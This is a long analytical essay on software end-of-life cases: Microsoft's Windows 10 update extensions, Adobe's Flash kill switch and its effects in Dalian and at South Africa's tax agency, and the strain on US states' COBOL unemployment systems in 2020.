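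Lansweeper, a company whose software lists the devices on business networks, found Windows 10 on one in six business Windows machines, and on more than one in five at small and medium-sized companies. This count is more direct but leaves out home computers and covers only organisations that use such software. The Windows 10 machines had an average of 1,903 known, unrepaired flaws, against 652 for Windows 11 machines. A gap this large suggests that many Windows 10 machines were not getting the extended updates, or that their owners had not installed them.

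Two reports by the same journalist give different impressions of whether the fees worked. *Windows 10 still powers 1 in 6 PCs* (Hale, 2026) reported in July that 16.9% of Windows PCs were still on Windows 10 and that migration was slowing. *Users are finally switching over to Windows 11* (Hale, 2026) attributed faster migration in October mainly to the coming price increase. Both could be right, because an annual fee gives companies the most reason to switch just before they renew. But the Dutch article still gave Lansweeper's figure as one in six in November, so the October rush was small unless the article was repeating an older count.

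### Users whose computers could not run Windows 11

Some people stayed on Windows 10 because their PCs did not qualify for Windows 11. It officially requires a fairly recent processor, a security chip called TPM 2.0 that protects encryption keys, and Secure Boot, which checks for tampering as the computer starts. Particle.news' *Microsoft Extends Free Windows 10 Security Updates to October 2026* cites an analysis by the software company ControlUp, which found that 13% of business PCs and one in four consumer PCs did not meet the requirements. In a survey of more than 3,500 consumers by Euroconsumers (2025), 22% were using Windows 10 on PCs from 2017 or earlier that could not run Windows 11.

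Euroconsumers also repeated an estimate that more than 850 million Windows 10 devices could not upgrade to Windows 11, which is far too high. Applying StatCounter's figure for Windows 10's share at the deadline to Microsoft's 1.4 billion devices gives only about 580 million Windows 10 machines in total, including those that could upgrade.

Euroconsumers' comparison with earlier versions is better, though not entirely right. Microsoft ended support for Windows 10 four years after launching Windows 11, while XP users had seven years after the launch of Vista, and moving from Windows 7 or 8 to Windows 10 did not usually require a new computer. But Euroconsumers also said that only a small share of users still relied on earlier versions when their support ended, which is wrong because XP was still on more than a quarter of desktops.

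Microsoft defends the requirements as security measures, citing a survey it commissioned that reported a 62% drop in security incidents on new Windows 11 PCs. Even if the figure is accurate, companies that buy new computers may also be more careful in other ways.

Old hardware was probably not the main reason businesses delayed at first. Briefly's *Windows 11 growth slows as millions stick with Windows 10* quotes a view from late 2025 that blames slow change management, the process of planning and approving changes to a company's systems. By mid-2026 hardware could explain more of the delay. If 13% of business PCs were too old for Windows 11 in 2025 and about 17% of PCs still ran Windows 10 in July 2026, unsuitable machines may have made up much of that 17%. The comparison is rough because the samples differ and companies had replaced some old machines in the meantime. A higher fee can hurry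 a company that is slow to plan, but the owner of an unsuitable computer has to buy a new one, keep paying or do without patches.

### The consumer deadline moves

As Microsoft had planned, the first year of paid updates for businesses ended on 13 October 2026 and the price doubled to $122, according to ServerNews' *ESU на носу* (2026). A month earlier, Bissett's *Microsoft Moved the Windows 10 Deadline in a Footnote* (2026) had found the published business dates unchanged. Microsoft has also set the same starting price and yearly doubling for a specialised edition, Windows 10 Enterprise LTSB 2016, according to schneider.im's *Microsoft Windows and Windows Server 2016*.

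Consumer coverage was also due to end on 13 October 2026, but on 25 June Microsoft extended it to 12 October 2027. People who had already enrolled got the second year automatically at no extra cost, and others could still join on the old terms. In the European Economic Area, users only needed to be signed in with a Microsoft account, according to Licensing School's *Windows 10 ESUs for consumers*.

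Microsoft made the change by adding an editor's note to its year-old announcement and editing its support page. TweakTown's *Microsoft quietly extends Windows 10 security updates to 2027* reports that the company later confirmed it was not a mistake. Even Bissett's website, which tracks end-of-support dates, gave the old date on some pages for another 76 days. Users who relied on such pages might have thought it was too late to enrol. In September 2026, Microsoft released a record 966 fixes across its products, including two for flaws that attackers were already using. Only enrolled Windows 10 computers got the fixes that applied to them.

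Microsoft said it extended support to give customers more time to move to a new Windows 11 PC. Office Watch's *Windows 10 Support Extended Again* (2026) described the company as having "blinked a second time", and TweakTown thought users who refused to move had forced the decision. In New Zealand, Gelling's *Triumph for Windows 10 users as Microsoft extends free support* (2026) welcomed the extension as a win for consumers.

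The evidence suggests that the extra updates for businesses were a planned exception. Microsoft announced the prices early, raised them on schedule and has kept to its final date so far, although the price's effect on migration is harder to establish. Microsoft extended the deadline for consumers because many of them were still using Windows 10. It began with one year for $30, then offered free updates with conditions, dropped most of the conditions in Europe and finally gave everyone who enrolled a second year. The European change followed a campaign backed by a legal argument. Nobody outside Microsoft knows how much the number of remaining users, the price of new PCs or further pressure contributed to the 2026 extension.

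Microsoft also had less to lose by giving way to consumers. It had already promised business customers patches until October 2028, so the fixes would exist anyway, as with XP in 2017. Directions on Microsoft also pointed out that unpatched PCs would endanger other users. Both reasons will still apply in October 2027, and Which? already tells readers that updates will stop then unless Microsoft "extends it again".

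But each extension makes the next deadline less believable. Someone who bought a computer in the spring of 2026 to beat the October deadline paid the higher price before Microsoft moved the date, while someone who had enrolled and ignored the deadline got another year of patches free.

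## Adobe Flash: a shutdown date built into the program

Microsoft moved its deadline for home users of Windows 10 when many of them were still using it, but Adobe built a deadline into Flash Player. Recent versions stopped playing content on 12 January 2021, whether or not their users were ready.

Flash Player was a free program, usually a browser add-on, that played animations, videos and games on web pages. Organisations also used Flash to build forms and control panels that staff or customers opened in a browser. Someone who lost a Flash game could find another, but a tax office or railway that had built its own tools in Flash had to pay somebody to rebuild them.

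### Why Adobe and the browser makers wanted it gone

Kaspersky's *Gone in a Flash* explains that a Flash animation was a small program. The visitor's computer downloaded it, and Flash Player ran it. Nearly every computer on the internet had the player, and if it had a flaw, an attacker could use a web page to run hostile code on the visitor's machine. Apple kept Flash off the iPhone partly because of its poor security, and complained in 2010 that it also crashed and drained the battery.

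Browser makers built most of Flash's abilities into their browsers, using open standards such as HTML5. In 2014, 80% of desktop Chrome users visited a site with Flash each day. Google's *Saying goodbye to Flash in Chrome* put the figure at 17% by July 2017, and Wccftech's *End of Flash Is Close* reported about 8% by early 2018. Browser makers caused some of this decline by no longer playing Flash automatically and making users click to allow it.

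Adobe announced the end of Flash on 25 July 2017, together with Apple, Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla. Fortune (2017) reported that browser makers were phasing Flash out because of its many security holes and bugs, while Adobe's *Flash & the Future of Interactive Content* gives only one reason, that open standards had become a good alternative. Adobe promised regular security patches until the end of 2020, which gave users almost three and a half years to migrate.

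The announcement gave users years of warning that Adobe would stop updating and distributing Flash Player, but it did not say that installed copies would stop working. The kill switch became public only in 2020, when Adobe published a general information page about the end of Flash. Data Horde's *Adobe’s “End of Life” Killswitch for Flash Player* (2020) pointed out that the page's wording implied a kill switch. On 10 December it recorded the exact date of the block, 12 January 2021, which left users 33 days to prepare.

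### A date check

When someone opened a page with Flash content, Flash Player read the computer's clock. If the date was 12 January 2021 or later, it showed a small button in place of the content that linked to Adobe's page about the end of Flash. Data Horde found that content already on the screen kept running until the user reloaded the page.

The player relied on the computer's own clock and did not have to contact Adobe, so the block could work even on a network with no internet connection. But Adobe could not cancel the block remotely. To postpone the date, it would have had to get a new version of Flash onto every affected machine.

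Adobe had included the check in releases since mid-2020. NDTV reported that it was already there before the final update of December 2020, so skipping that update did not avoid the block. The last version without the check was 32.0.0.371, from May 2020, which users shared on Adobe's support forum, Adobe Community, on the day of the block. The check therefore disabled the most recently patched copies, while older copies with more known flaws kept working.

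Browser makers stopped many of the older copies from working by removing support for every version of Flash. Apple had already dropped it from Safari in September 2020. Data Horde listed 19 January for its removal from Chrome and 26 January for Firefox, with Microsoft's Edge due at about the same time. The removals affected only people who updated their browsers.

Adobe (2021) said the block was for security, because it would no longer fix flaws in the player. Data Horde suspected that the company also wanted to avoid liability for attacks on unpatched copies. Adobe never said so, but it had seen Microsoft take some of the blame for unpatched copies of Windows XP.

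### Twenty hours in Dalian

The best-known failure occurred at a railway depot in Dalian, a city in northeastern China. On 15 January the depot described the failure in a post on the social network WeChat, with times for each episode and a good deal of military language. It deleted the post after readers laughed at it, but copies survived on the programming site GitHub. TechNode (2021) translated extracts, and HotHardware's *Adobe Finally Kills Flash* relied on a machine translation of the full post.

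The depot's computer room received the first call at about 8:15 on the morning of 12 January. A station could not open the internal website that showed the train schedule and the order of the train cars. Over the next half hour, stations across the network reported similar problems. Up to 30 stations were affected, according to a railway statement cited in *Adobe Flash Shutdown Halts Chinese Railroad for Over 16 Hours* (Gilboy, 2021). Staff made calls, searched the internet and discovered that Adobe had blocked Flash. TechNode's extract gives 8:16 as the time of this discovery, which is unlikely to be right because the first call came only about a minute earlier.

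Technicians connected to the computers remotely and restored old backups, which brought the screens back around noon. By 14:11 the station was "back in crisis" and could not use its printer. The staff split into hardware and software teams and kept restoring machines in groups through the afternoon and evening. At 22:00, after they had restored most of the computers, automatic updates disabled Flash again.

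The software team then tried an older copy of Flash from a backup computer that staff had kept offline. It worked at Wanjialing station at about 1:10 on 13 January. Roughly an hour later, staff replaced the hardware at another station to get Flash running there. By 2:30 all but one route was back in service, according to Gilboy, and at about 4:30 the depot reported that every station was operating normally.

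Sources disagree about when the kill switch took effect. An Adobe employee stated in Adobe Community's *End Of Life Adobe Flash Player exact 12th Jan end date/time* (2021) that the block would begin just after midnight in each user's time zone. HotHardware gives midnight Greenwich time, which is 8 a.m. in Dalian and fits the time of the first call much better. But the employee may still have been right, because a page left open overnight would have worked until the morning shift reloaded it.

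### Did the trains stop?

Apple Daily's *As Adobe Flash stops running, so do some railroads in China* (2021) reported a "complete shutdown" of the city's railways for up to 20 hours. The story spread quickly in English. Botgadget's *Deactivation of Flash cripples Chinese railroad for a day* (2021) reposts an article from the technology site Ars Technica under its original headline, which the site later softened.

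The details in Apple Daily's report describe something less serious. Staff could not view diagrams of train operations, work out the sequence of trains or plan shunting, or sorting cars into trains. The report mentions no cancelled services or stranded passengers.

The depot replaced its deleted post with a short statement that the fault had affected only newer computers and that no trains had stopped. It had an obvious reason to play the incident down. HotHardware thought the original post contradicted the statement and showed that trains could not run safely, but it relied on Google's translation software. TechNode's translators did not report this. The original post is also useful evidence because the depot wrote it to boast, before anybody had accused it of stopping the trains. The depot dwelt on a broken printer in that post, so it probably would have mentioned 20 hours without trains.

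Later Chinese reports, summarised in Frontend Focus' *South African government releases its own browser just to re-enable Flash support*, also concluded that traffic had never stopped and that the failure was in an internal statistics system. The planning screens failed, but the trains almost certainly kept running. Work in the rail yards may well have slowed, though none of the accounts measures any delay.

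The depot's remark about newer computers is also plausible, because those machines were more likely to have a recent copy of Flash with the date check. An old computer that nobody had updated would have been unaffected. Automatic updates also explain the relapse at 22:00, because they undid the repair after backups had restored a working copy.

Accounts of the final fix differ. Apple Daily calls it a pirated version of Flash. HotHardware and Moegirlpedia, a user-written Chinese encyclopedia, describe an older copy. Frontend Focus reports that the system moved to a special edition that Adobe offers only in China. The depot may have done both, using the old copy that night and installing the Chinese edition afterwards. "Pirated" is a somewhat strong word for an old copy of a free program, though Adobe had not authorised anyone to keep using it in this way.

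The incident looks more avoidable because China had its own edition of Flash. Silicon UK's *Adobe Delivers Final Update For Flash Player* quotes Adobe's notice that the last release was for regions outside mainland China, where a separate version would continue. The depot was therefore in one of the few places where it could have kept a supported version without rebuilding anything. Its computers seem to have had the international edition.

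### The exceptions

Adobe let companies exempt particular websites from the block. An administrator could list addresses in a configuration file, and Flash Player would keep playing content from them after 12 January. An Adobe employee explained in Adobe Community's *How to use mms.cfg file after Dec 2020* (2020) that some businesses had essential internal applications that needed Flash, and the list would keep those running without reopening Flash to the whole web. The list could not contain an entry that allowed every site.

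The list worked only in browsers that still accepted Flash. Forum users found that it worked in Internet Explorer and the old version of Edge but not in the new one. Adobe strongly discouraged companies from using the list and offered no support for it. One administrator still expected to need Flash for at least another ten years, because so much server management software depended on it.

After 2020, companies that wanted security updates or commercial support had to go to Harman, Adobe's official distributor for business customers. Harman could also help convert old Flash content or package it in an application that opened nothing else. This extended support let Adobe stop work on the public version while customers who seriously needed Flash, and could pay, kept a patched one. Wipro had taken over the work by December 2025.

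Adobe's statements do not explain why China kept its own edition. The most likely reason is demand, since TechNode reported that the Chinese government still used Flash widely. A local company, Zhongcheng, distributes the edition with a helper program that shows advertisements, so it probably also has a commercial reason to continue. Zhongcheng released a new version as recently as June 2026. People outside China have removed the advertising and location check from this edition and shared it, and in October 2021 Adobe filed a copyright complaint against one of these projects.

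The South African Revenue Service (SARS) made its own exception to the block. Taxpayers file returns through its website, where some of the forms were in Flash. After the block, SARS (2021) apologised and admitted that it had misread Adobe's notice. It had known that support would end but "erred" in thinking that Flash would still work afterwards. Software usually does keep working after support ends, and Adobe's 2017 announcement read as if Flash would too. By the second half of 2020, however, Adobe's website gave careful readers enough warning that it would not.

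SARS had converted the forms that most people used and left the rest for 2021. A spokesperson told BusinessLIVE that 44 forms had already moved to HTML5 and six had not (*Nothing very flash about Sars's eFiling tech*, 2021). Frontend Focus is therefore wrong that the agency could receive no online filings after 12 January. It also calls the conversion trivial for any web developer, but SARS had already explained that its forms contained thousands of technical and administrative rules for checking what taxpayers entered. Reproducing and testing all those rules in HTML5 is harder than drawing the forms.

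On 24 January SARS's *Update on Adobe Flash player issues* (2021) offered taxpayers a browser that still ran Flash. The agency had built it from Chromium, the open-source code behind Chrome. The browser opened only the SARS website and ran only on Windows, so people with a Mac or only a phone still could not submit the six forms. SARS also extended the filing deadline to 15 February. Its branches had closed in late December because of the pandemic, which left people with few other ways to file.

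Security specialists told ITWeb that attackers might use Flash's flaws to get into the agency's systems. The risk was smaller than with an ordinary browser. An attacker could not lure a taxpayer to a hostile page, because the SARS browser would not open it. The attacker would first have had to tamper with the tax site or the connection to it. In December, SARS (2021) announced that it had converted every form and would withdraw the browser from the 13th. It asked taxpayers to uninstall their copies.

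### What the block achieved

The kill switch changed little for most people. Few Chrome users still came across Flash on a given day, and the main browsers were about to remove it anyway, so Adobe's block brought the end forward by only a week or two. It had more effect on company networks, where people were most likely to depend on Flash and where administrators could hold back browser updates or keep using Internet Explorer. Without the block, Flash might have stayed in use there without patches for as long as Windows XP did.

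Adobe kept to its date and did not release a version without the check after the trouble in Dalian or South Africa. It was in a better position to refuse than Microsoft had been. Flash Player was free, so Adobe lost no sales by ending it. A replacement already existed, and the browser makers were removing Flash on nearly the same schedule, so frustrated users could not easily switch to a competitor. The customers with the strongest case for more time could pay Harman for it.

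Still, some users moved to less secure copies. In Adobe Community's *Question regarding Kill Switch* (2020), a customer who needed more time to migrate asked in December for the latest version without the check, to run on a separate virtual machine. Another asked in Adobe Community (2020) which version had introduced the "time bomb". An Adobe employee advised against going back to older versions because of their security flaws, and the customer replied that this had not been the question. When the block took effect, people on the forum recommended an old installer from a games website. Adobe warned that unofficial downloads were a common source of viruses, but it had removed its own download pages, so these users had nowhere safer to get an installer.

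Nobody has counted the people who did this, but they were probably a small share of former users. The customer with the virtual machine may have been fairly safe if the machine was cut off from the internet. But an old copy on an office computer was less secure than the final version would have been without a kill switch, because it lacked the last months of patches.

A better warning might have prevented much of the trouble. The Dalian depot and SARS learned how the block affected them only when it began, much as some developers have repaired their applications only after the AI model behind them was gone. Another year of announcements might not have reached the depot. Adobe could instead have built in a trial that blocked content for an hour one morning in the autumn of 2020. Administrators would have found out which of their systems still needed Flash while they had time to ask for the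 allow-list or call Harman.

The block also may not have made either organisation migrate sooner. The depot fixed its screens by going back to an older version of Flash. SARS finished converting its last six forms in December 2021, but it had already planned to convert them that year.

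## COBOL unemployment systems in the 2020 surge

American states wanted to replace the COBOL systems they used to pay unemployment benefits in 2020, though no vendor was trying to withdraw them. IBM sold many of the mainframes (large central computers) that run such systems, and its newest models still support the language. All 50 states had once used COBOL for this work, and 22 had dropped it by 2020. The other 28 still depended on it when the pandemic put millions of people out of work within weeks. Many payments came months late, and several state governments blamed COBOL.

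### Old code behind newer websites

*Built to Last*, by the historian Mar Hicks (2020), traces COBOL (Common Business-Oriented Language) to 1959, when Mary Hawes of the computer maker Burroughs called for a language that could handle finance and accounting on any manufacturer's machine. Its designers used English words so that managers and later programmers could follow the code. Hicks gives the example MULTIPLY EARNINGS BY TAXRATE GIVING SOCIAL-SECUR ROUNDED, which calculates a social security payment to the nearest cent. By 1970 COBOL was the most widely used programming language in the world.

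A single line of COBOL is easy to read, but Wisconsin's unemployment system had about 8.6 million lines in 2020, and programmers had been altering it for 50 years. *COBOLing Together UI Benefits* (Navarrete, 2026), a study by an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, describes the code in such systems as often so tangled that even policy changes are hard to implement. A new rule about who qualifies might also affect the weekly amount, the letters to claimants and the state's accounts, and a programmer has to find every part of the code that needs to change.

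By 2019 most claimants filed through a website that collected their answers and sent them to the COBOL program on the mainframe. In New Jersey the website was written in Java, a much newer language. A claim therefore had to pass through two generations of software, and sometimes a person, before it was paid.

### What happened to a claim

Before paying a cook who lost a restaurant job in March 2020 and filed in April, Wisconsin had to decide whether the cook was eligible. *Unemployment Insurance* (Pandya, 2021) sets out the usual tests. A claimant must have earned a minimum amount during a "base period", typically the first four of the last five completed calendar quarters, which for an April 2020 claim was calendar year 2019. The claimant must also have lost the job involuntarily, so a state can refuse somebody who quit without a good reason or was fired for misconduct.

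If the cook passed, the state calculated a weekly benefit from the same past wages, within a minimum and maximum, and sent the first payment. Under the federal standard for regular benefits, states should pay 87% of claimants within 14 or 21 days, depending on whether the state has an unpaid waiting week. A claim the system rejected went to an adjudicator, a staff member who reviewed and decided it.

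The websites for filing claims were the first bottleneck. New claims across the country rose from 211,000 a week to 6 million between early March and early April, according to *Our Unemployment System Needs Modernizing. Trump Is Doing the Opposite*, a report from the think tank The Century Foundation. They stayed above the pre-pandemic record of 695,000 in every remaining week of 2020. Many sites crashed, which sent people to call centres that were already full. In many states, claimants who forgot a password had to phone for a new one, which sometimes took hundreds of attempts, and then wait for it to arrive by post. Some sites logged people out without warning, and others did not let them go back to correct an answer. People who could not tell whether their claim had gone through sometimes filed again, which added to the load.

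Wisconsin's system rejected more than 250,000 claims in 2020, compared with between 50,000 and 100,000 in earlier years. The state increased the number of adjudicators handling them from 16 to 140. On these figures, the number of rejected claims per adjudicator fell from at least 3,000 a year to about 1,800, so the unit should have kept up. In June, however, the state was still processing claims from March. Navarrete argues that this was because new federal programmes made each rejected claim more complicated. Many of the 124 extra staff must also have been learning the job, and they were probably not all there from the start.

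Those programmes came from the CARES Act of 27 March 2020. One paid people whom ordinary unemployment insurance did not cover, such as the self-employed and gig workers. States normally check claims against the wages employers report, but self-employed people have no employer to report their earnings. By August 2020 this programme supported 14.6 million people, half of all recipients, according to *7 things we learned about unemployment insurance during the pandemic*, by the workers' rights group NELP. Another programme gave up to 13 more weeks of payments to people who had used up their regular benefits. The third added $600 a week to everyone's payment.

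The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *COVID-19* (2021), an audit of the three programmes, measured how long states took to make a first payment after Congress passed the act. The average was 25 days for the $600 supplement, 38 for the self-employed and 50 for the extra weeks, with individual states taking from 3 to 111 days. These figures don't include how long claimants waited once a state had started paying. The auditors blamed outdated computer systems, too few staff and, according to state officials, late and unclear federal guidance. Nextgov's *Legacy tech hindered delivery of unemployment benefits during the pandemic, IG finds* (2021) reports that the auditors also saw a "clear correlation" between how modern a state's system was and how soon it made the first payments.

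The difficulty continued after the first emergency. Congress extended the benefits again in December 2020, and Iowa, which used COBOL, spent more than a month on the programming, according to *COBOL programming language behind Iowa’s unemployment system over 60 years old* (Steppe, 2021). Rhode Island had avoided some of this trouble by building a cloud-based system, separate from its old one, within ten days of the CARES Act to collect, check and pay claims for the supplement.

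### Why everyone got the same $600

Before the pandemic, unemployment benefits in a typical state replaced only part of a worker's wages. Many of the people designing the CARES Act wanted to raise that share, but they knew the state systems were old and slow. Navarrete's source is Wendell Primus, a senior adviser to Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House. Pandya offers the same explanation as plausible but doesn't cite anyone involved.

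To top up benefits to, say, 100% of past pay, a program has to look up each claimant's wages, subtract the state benefit and store the difference. A flat supplement only requires adding the same number every time. The flat $600 weekly supplement was faster but badly matched to what people had lost. Someone who had earned $600 a week and received $300 from the state now got $900, while someone who had earned $1,500 and received $500 got $1,100. The median recipient received more from unemployment insurance than from their old job.

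Some politicians objected to paying people more than they had earned. In July 2020 the Labor Department asked states how long they would need to link the supplement to wages, and acknowledged that such changes were "heavy lifts". The $600 supplement expired at the end of that month. Congress revived it in December at another flat amount, $300. Payments under the scheme totalled $442.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *How Did COVID-19 Unemployment Insurance Benefits Impact Consumer Spending and Employment?* Old state software was thus part of the reason Congress distributed one of its largest relief programmes in flat amounts, even in states that had replaced theirs.

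### Comparing COBOL states with the rest

Navarrete tried to measure what the old systems cost the economy. The study divides the 50 states by whether their benefit system used COBOL in 2020, as a proxy for whether the state had failed to modernise it. COBOL use can be looked up, whereas nearly every state can claim to be in the middle of modernising. Navarrete identified 26 states' systems from news articles and most of the others from emails to officials or a national technology centre for state agencies. Using the agencies' own classification of outdated systems would reclassify only Alabama and Nebraska, and the results still hold.

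The spending figures come from a public database that covers about 10% of all credit and debit card purchases in the United States. They show each state's daily spending from February to December 2020 relative to its January level, adjusted for the usual seasonal pattern. Card spending makes up roughly half of all consumption; people pay rent and many medical bills in other ways.

Navarrete compares the two groups with a method called two-way fixed effects. It gives each state its own baseline, so a lasting difference between, say, California and Florida drops out. It also gives each day its own baseline, which removes anything that hit the whole country at once, such as the first shock of the pandemic. With the starting date set at 13 March, when the federal government declared an emergency, what remains is in essence:

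(change in COBOL states) − (change in other states)

If spending fell by ten points in one group and seven in the other, the estimated effect of an old system would be three points. This estimate is right only if spending in the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel. It did in the weeks before the emergency, and official yearly figures for 2012 to 2019 look similar. But the groups might still have reacted differently to the pandemic for reasons unrelated to computers, so Navarrete adds controls, which adjust for other differences between states. Each row below keeps the adjustments from the rows above it.

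| What the comparison adjusts for | Extra fall in spending in COBOL states |
|---|---|
| State and day only | 4.1 points |
| Republican share of the 2016 vote | 2.8 points |
| New Covid cases and deaths | 2.8 points |
| Five other state characteristics | 2.6 points |
| State unemployment rate | 2.4 points |

The five characteristics are the size of the hotel and restaurant industry, the urban share of the population, the generosity of benefits, poverty and education. Navarrete prefers the 2.8-point estimate and treats 2.4 as a cautious lower figure, because late benefits may themselves affect unemployment. The gap opened in early April, after the surge in claims. It was widest 11 weeks after the emergency declaration and was still 2.4 points at the end of the year.

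An October 2021 draft, which readers discussed on Slashdot under *COBOLing Together Unemployment Insurance Benefits*, put the average effect at 4.4 points, higher than the current estimate. The 2026 draft estimates 4.1 points before adjusting for politics, so that adjustment probably accounts for most of the reduction.

Benefits also arrived later. The share of claims that took more than 70 days to pay rose 2.1 percentage points more in COBOL states than elsewhere, or about 4 points more with the fuller set of controls. The federal data cover only regular benefits and don't show how far past 70 days people waited or how long they spent trying to file, so Navarrete considers the estimate a lower bound.

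### From card spending to $40 billion

Navarrete roughly estimates how much output was lost through the fall in spending. The calculation starts with a year's consumer spending in the 28 COBOL states, excluding cars, housing, health care and other categories that card data mostly miss. The published result implies that this spending totaled about $4.3 trillion. Navarrete takes 2.8% of that total and counts only the 121 days from April to July 2020 when the $600 supplement was available, which gives $40 billion, or about 0.3% of those states' output.

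An earlier version by Navarrete (2024) gave $105 billion for the same 2.8 points. That version described the loss as running from mid-March to the end of December, which is 294 days. Stretching the new figure over 294 days gives about $97 billion, so the new version's shorter period explains most of the difference. Larson (2026), in *Don't Inhale*, a column in WIRED, still used the $105 billion figure to show what COBOL cost the country.

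A loss in the tens of billions of dollars is plausible, but Navarrete's study cannot establish a minimum of $40 billion. Navarrete describes the loss as "at least" that much because the calculation leaves out several months and some kinds of spending. However, the margin of error around the 2.8 points runs from roughly 0.2 to 5.4, which would put the loss between about $3 billion and $77 billion. Some of the missing purchases would also have been imports, which do not count towards American output.

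Wisconsin signed a contract in 2021 to replace much of its old system for up to $16.5 million over four years. At that price, all 28 states could have modernised their systems for less than $500 million. This estimate assumes that the work stays within budget and that Wisconsin's costs are typical, which is optimistic for a large state. California began planning a new system after the 2008 recession, expected the project to take 11 years, and was still choosing a contractor when the pandemic arrived.

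### Was it the computers?

The strongest rival explanation for the fall in spending is politics. States that still used COBOL leaned Democratic. They included California and New Jersey, but not Florida or North Carolina. People in COBOL states also stayed at home more during the pandemic, according to mobile phone data, even though Covid cases and deaths were similar in the other states. People who avoid restaurants for fear of infection spend less whether or not the state pays benefits on time.

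Adjusting for the 2016 Republican vote share cut the estimate by about a third. That share only roughly measures how cautious people were in 2020 or how long a governor kept shops closed, so a better measure might have cut the estimate further. When Navarrete added the governor's party to the other controls, the effect fell to 2.1 points. As another check, Navarrete picked 28 states at random 1,000 times and treated them as the COBOL states. The real gap differed from these simulated gaps only at the 10% significance level, a weaker standard than the usual 5%.

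The pattern of purchases gives some support to Navarrete's side. Spending on goods such as groceries and clothes fell 3.4 points further in COBOL states, the largest effect of any category. A state's politics was strongly related to spending on in-person services, as one would expect if caution kept people away from restaurants, but had no clear relationship with spending on goods. Caution is therefore a poor explanation for the larger drop in goods spending, and late benefits are a better one. COBOL states also received about as much as other states from food assistance, stimulus payments and emergency business loans, so differences in other federal aid are unlikely to explain the gap.

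The results by income are harder to interpret. Navarrete found no clear effect among the richest quarter of consumers, who were least likely to lose their jobs, but also none among the poorest quarter, who should have suffered most from a missing payment. The data for the poorest quarter are noisier, which may fully explain the result. Navarrete also suggests that poorer people persisted with difficult applications because they needed the money more, though persistence would not have made the payments arrive sooner.

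The estimate of how many people gave up on applying is weaker still. One version of Navarrete's analysis implies that 4.5 million people in COBOL states never got benefits because the process discouraged them, but the effect disappears after an adjustment for how generous each state's benefits were.

Before the pandemic, COBOL states had fewer long delays than other states. Navarrete takes this as a sign that the old systems handled ordinary work well and failed only under a surge of claims and new rules. That is reasonable, but the two groups were already converging just before the pandemic, and some of the later change could have been part of that trend. Convergence cannot explain all of the change, because long delays affected under 1% of claims in the average state in 2019, but it could account for a meaningful part of the 2.1-point effect. The stated margin of error is also probably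 too narrow, because it does not allow for a backlog in one state lasting from month to month.

A larger objection is that states with old and new systems alike paid many claims late. From July to October 2020, at least a fifth of regular claims took more than 70 days in both groups, up from less than 2.5% before the pandemic. The difference between the groups is small compared with that increase. Florida had replaced its COBOL system years earlier, and the newer one failed too. The Century Foundation notes that modernised systems elsewhere also crashed. NELP's *Report Offers Recommendations for How States Can Successfully Modernize Technology* lists inaccessible websites, late payments and false accusations of fraud among the problems that some modernised systems caused before the pandemic.

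A state could pay benefits quickly with a COBOL mainframe. Communications of the ACM's *COBOL Programmers are Back In Demand. Seriously* lists New York among the states that relied on one. Of the 12 states in the inspector general's sample, eight could supply figures, and New York was one of only two that met the 21-day standard for the 13 extra weeks of benefits.

### The argument over COBOL

The dispute began in early April 2020, when New Jersey's governor, Phil Murphy, appealed for volunteers who knew COBOL. WHYY's *Why N.J. wants coders fluent in a 60-year-old language* reported that he was also seeking medical volunteers and protective equipment. About 3,000 people applied, and by 22 April officials told NPR that New Jersey was "sufficiently staffed on COBOL needs", in a report carried by Michigan Public (2020), although the appeal had suggested that the state had run out of people who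 could repair its computers.

Hicks argues that COBOL was a scapegoat. In New Jersey, the errors and slowdowns came from the Java website, while the COBOL program behind it kept working. An April 2020 article, in a copy credited to Common Dreams (2025), describes screenshots of the site showing Java-related error messages, so people might have run into errors before their claims reached any COBOL. Bill Hinshaw, who was in contact with the state at the time, told Communications of the ACM that the mainframe had processed every claim it received. He blamed the website because its designers had expected only a few hundred claims a week. Hinshaw has a reason to defend COBOL because he runs COBOL Cowboys, which supplies COBOL programmers, but the error messages also suggest that the website was at fault.

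Hicks traces the problem to budget cuts, arguing that states laid off the programmers who should have been maintaining the systems, then complained that nobody understood them. Hicks disputes the idea that COBOL skills were lost when an older generation retired, and points to a Facebook group of COBOL programmers in which most members were between 25 and 35, though such a group is a poor sample of the profession. Navarrete reports instead that demand for COBOL programmers exceeded supply even after some came out of retirement. New Jersey's experience supports Hicks on the number of applicants, at least in one state. But someone who knows COBOL still has to learn the particular system, which can take more time than states had in April 2020 when there are millions of lines of code.

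The Nebraska Office of the CIO's *Legacy Attitudes* (2021) also blames years of neglect. It rejects the word "legacy" for COBOL and mainframes because age does not make a system obsolete. The UK government's definition of legacy also disregards age, but its criteria include a shortage of people who can maintain the system. Under that definition, neglect can turn a sound COBOL program into a legacy system even if its code stays the same.

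Hicks and Hinshaw are convincing about the crashes but much less so about the new rules. A mainframe can process every claim it receives and still reject a quarter of a million of them for staff to examine, as Wisconsin's did. It can also run without a fault while programmers spend a month adding a federal extension, as they did in Iowa. Hicks's account of a stable COBOL program in New Jersey addresses neither problem. Understaffing may have contributed to both, and it is hard to separate the effects of having too few programmers from those of difficult code.

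Navarrete uses COBOL as a marker for an outdated unemployment system and does not claim that the language itself was at fault. COBOL can do anything a modern language can, but states that still ran it were also more likely to have a confusing website, no version for phones and a process that needed a lot of manual work. Navarrete concedes that the study cannot attribute the whole difference in spending to COBOL, and suggests that states could begin with cheaper repairs, such as making it easier to reset a password.

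This leaves less disagreement than the 2020 headlines implied. A state that had translated its COBOL into Java line by line, as some agencies now hope to do with AI, would still have had the same tangled rules, small website and 16 adjudicators. But if COBOL is a proxy for a whole set of problems, a state cannot use Navarrete's results to decide which one to fix first.

In a chapter of Navarrete (2024), *Essays on the Macroeconomic and Measurement Consequences of Government Systems*, Navarrete and three co-authors used the same division of states and found that applications to start a business were 6.6% lower per person in COBOL states from March to July 2020. Benefit payments per unemployed person also grew more slowly there, which fits the idea that old systems held back money, some of which people would have used to start businesses. But the states and their politics are the same as in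 the earlier research, so this study has the same limitation and is not a fully independent test.

### What the states replaced afterwards

In 2009, about 90% of state agencies reported that their unemployment systems ran on old hardware and programming languages such as COBOL. In 2020, 28 of 50 states still used COBOL to pay benefits, and Navarrete counted 22 states that had modernised. Nobody seems to have published a full count since. Connecticut, which used COBOL during the pandemic, has since replaced its mainframe with a new system, bringing the total to at least 23 by 2026. The true number is probably higher, because Wisconsin and others began replacing their systems after the pandemic.

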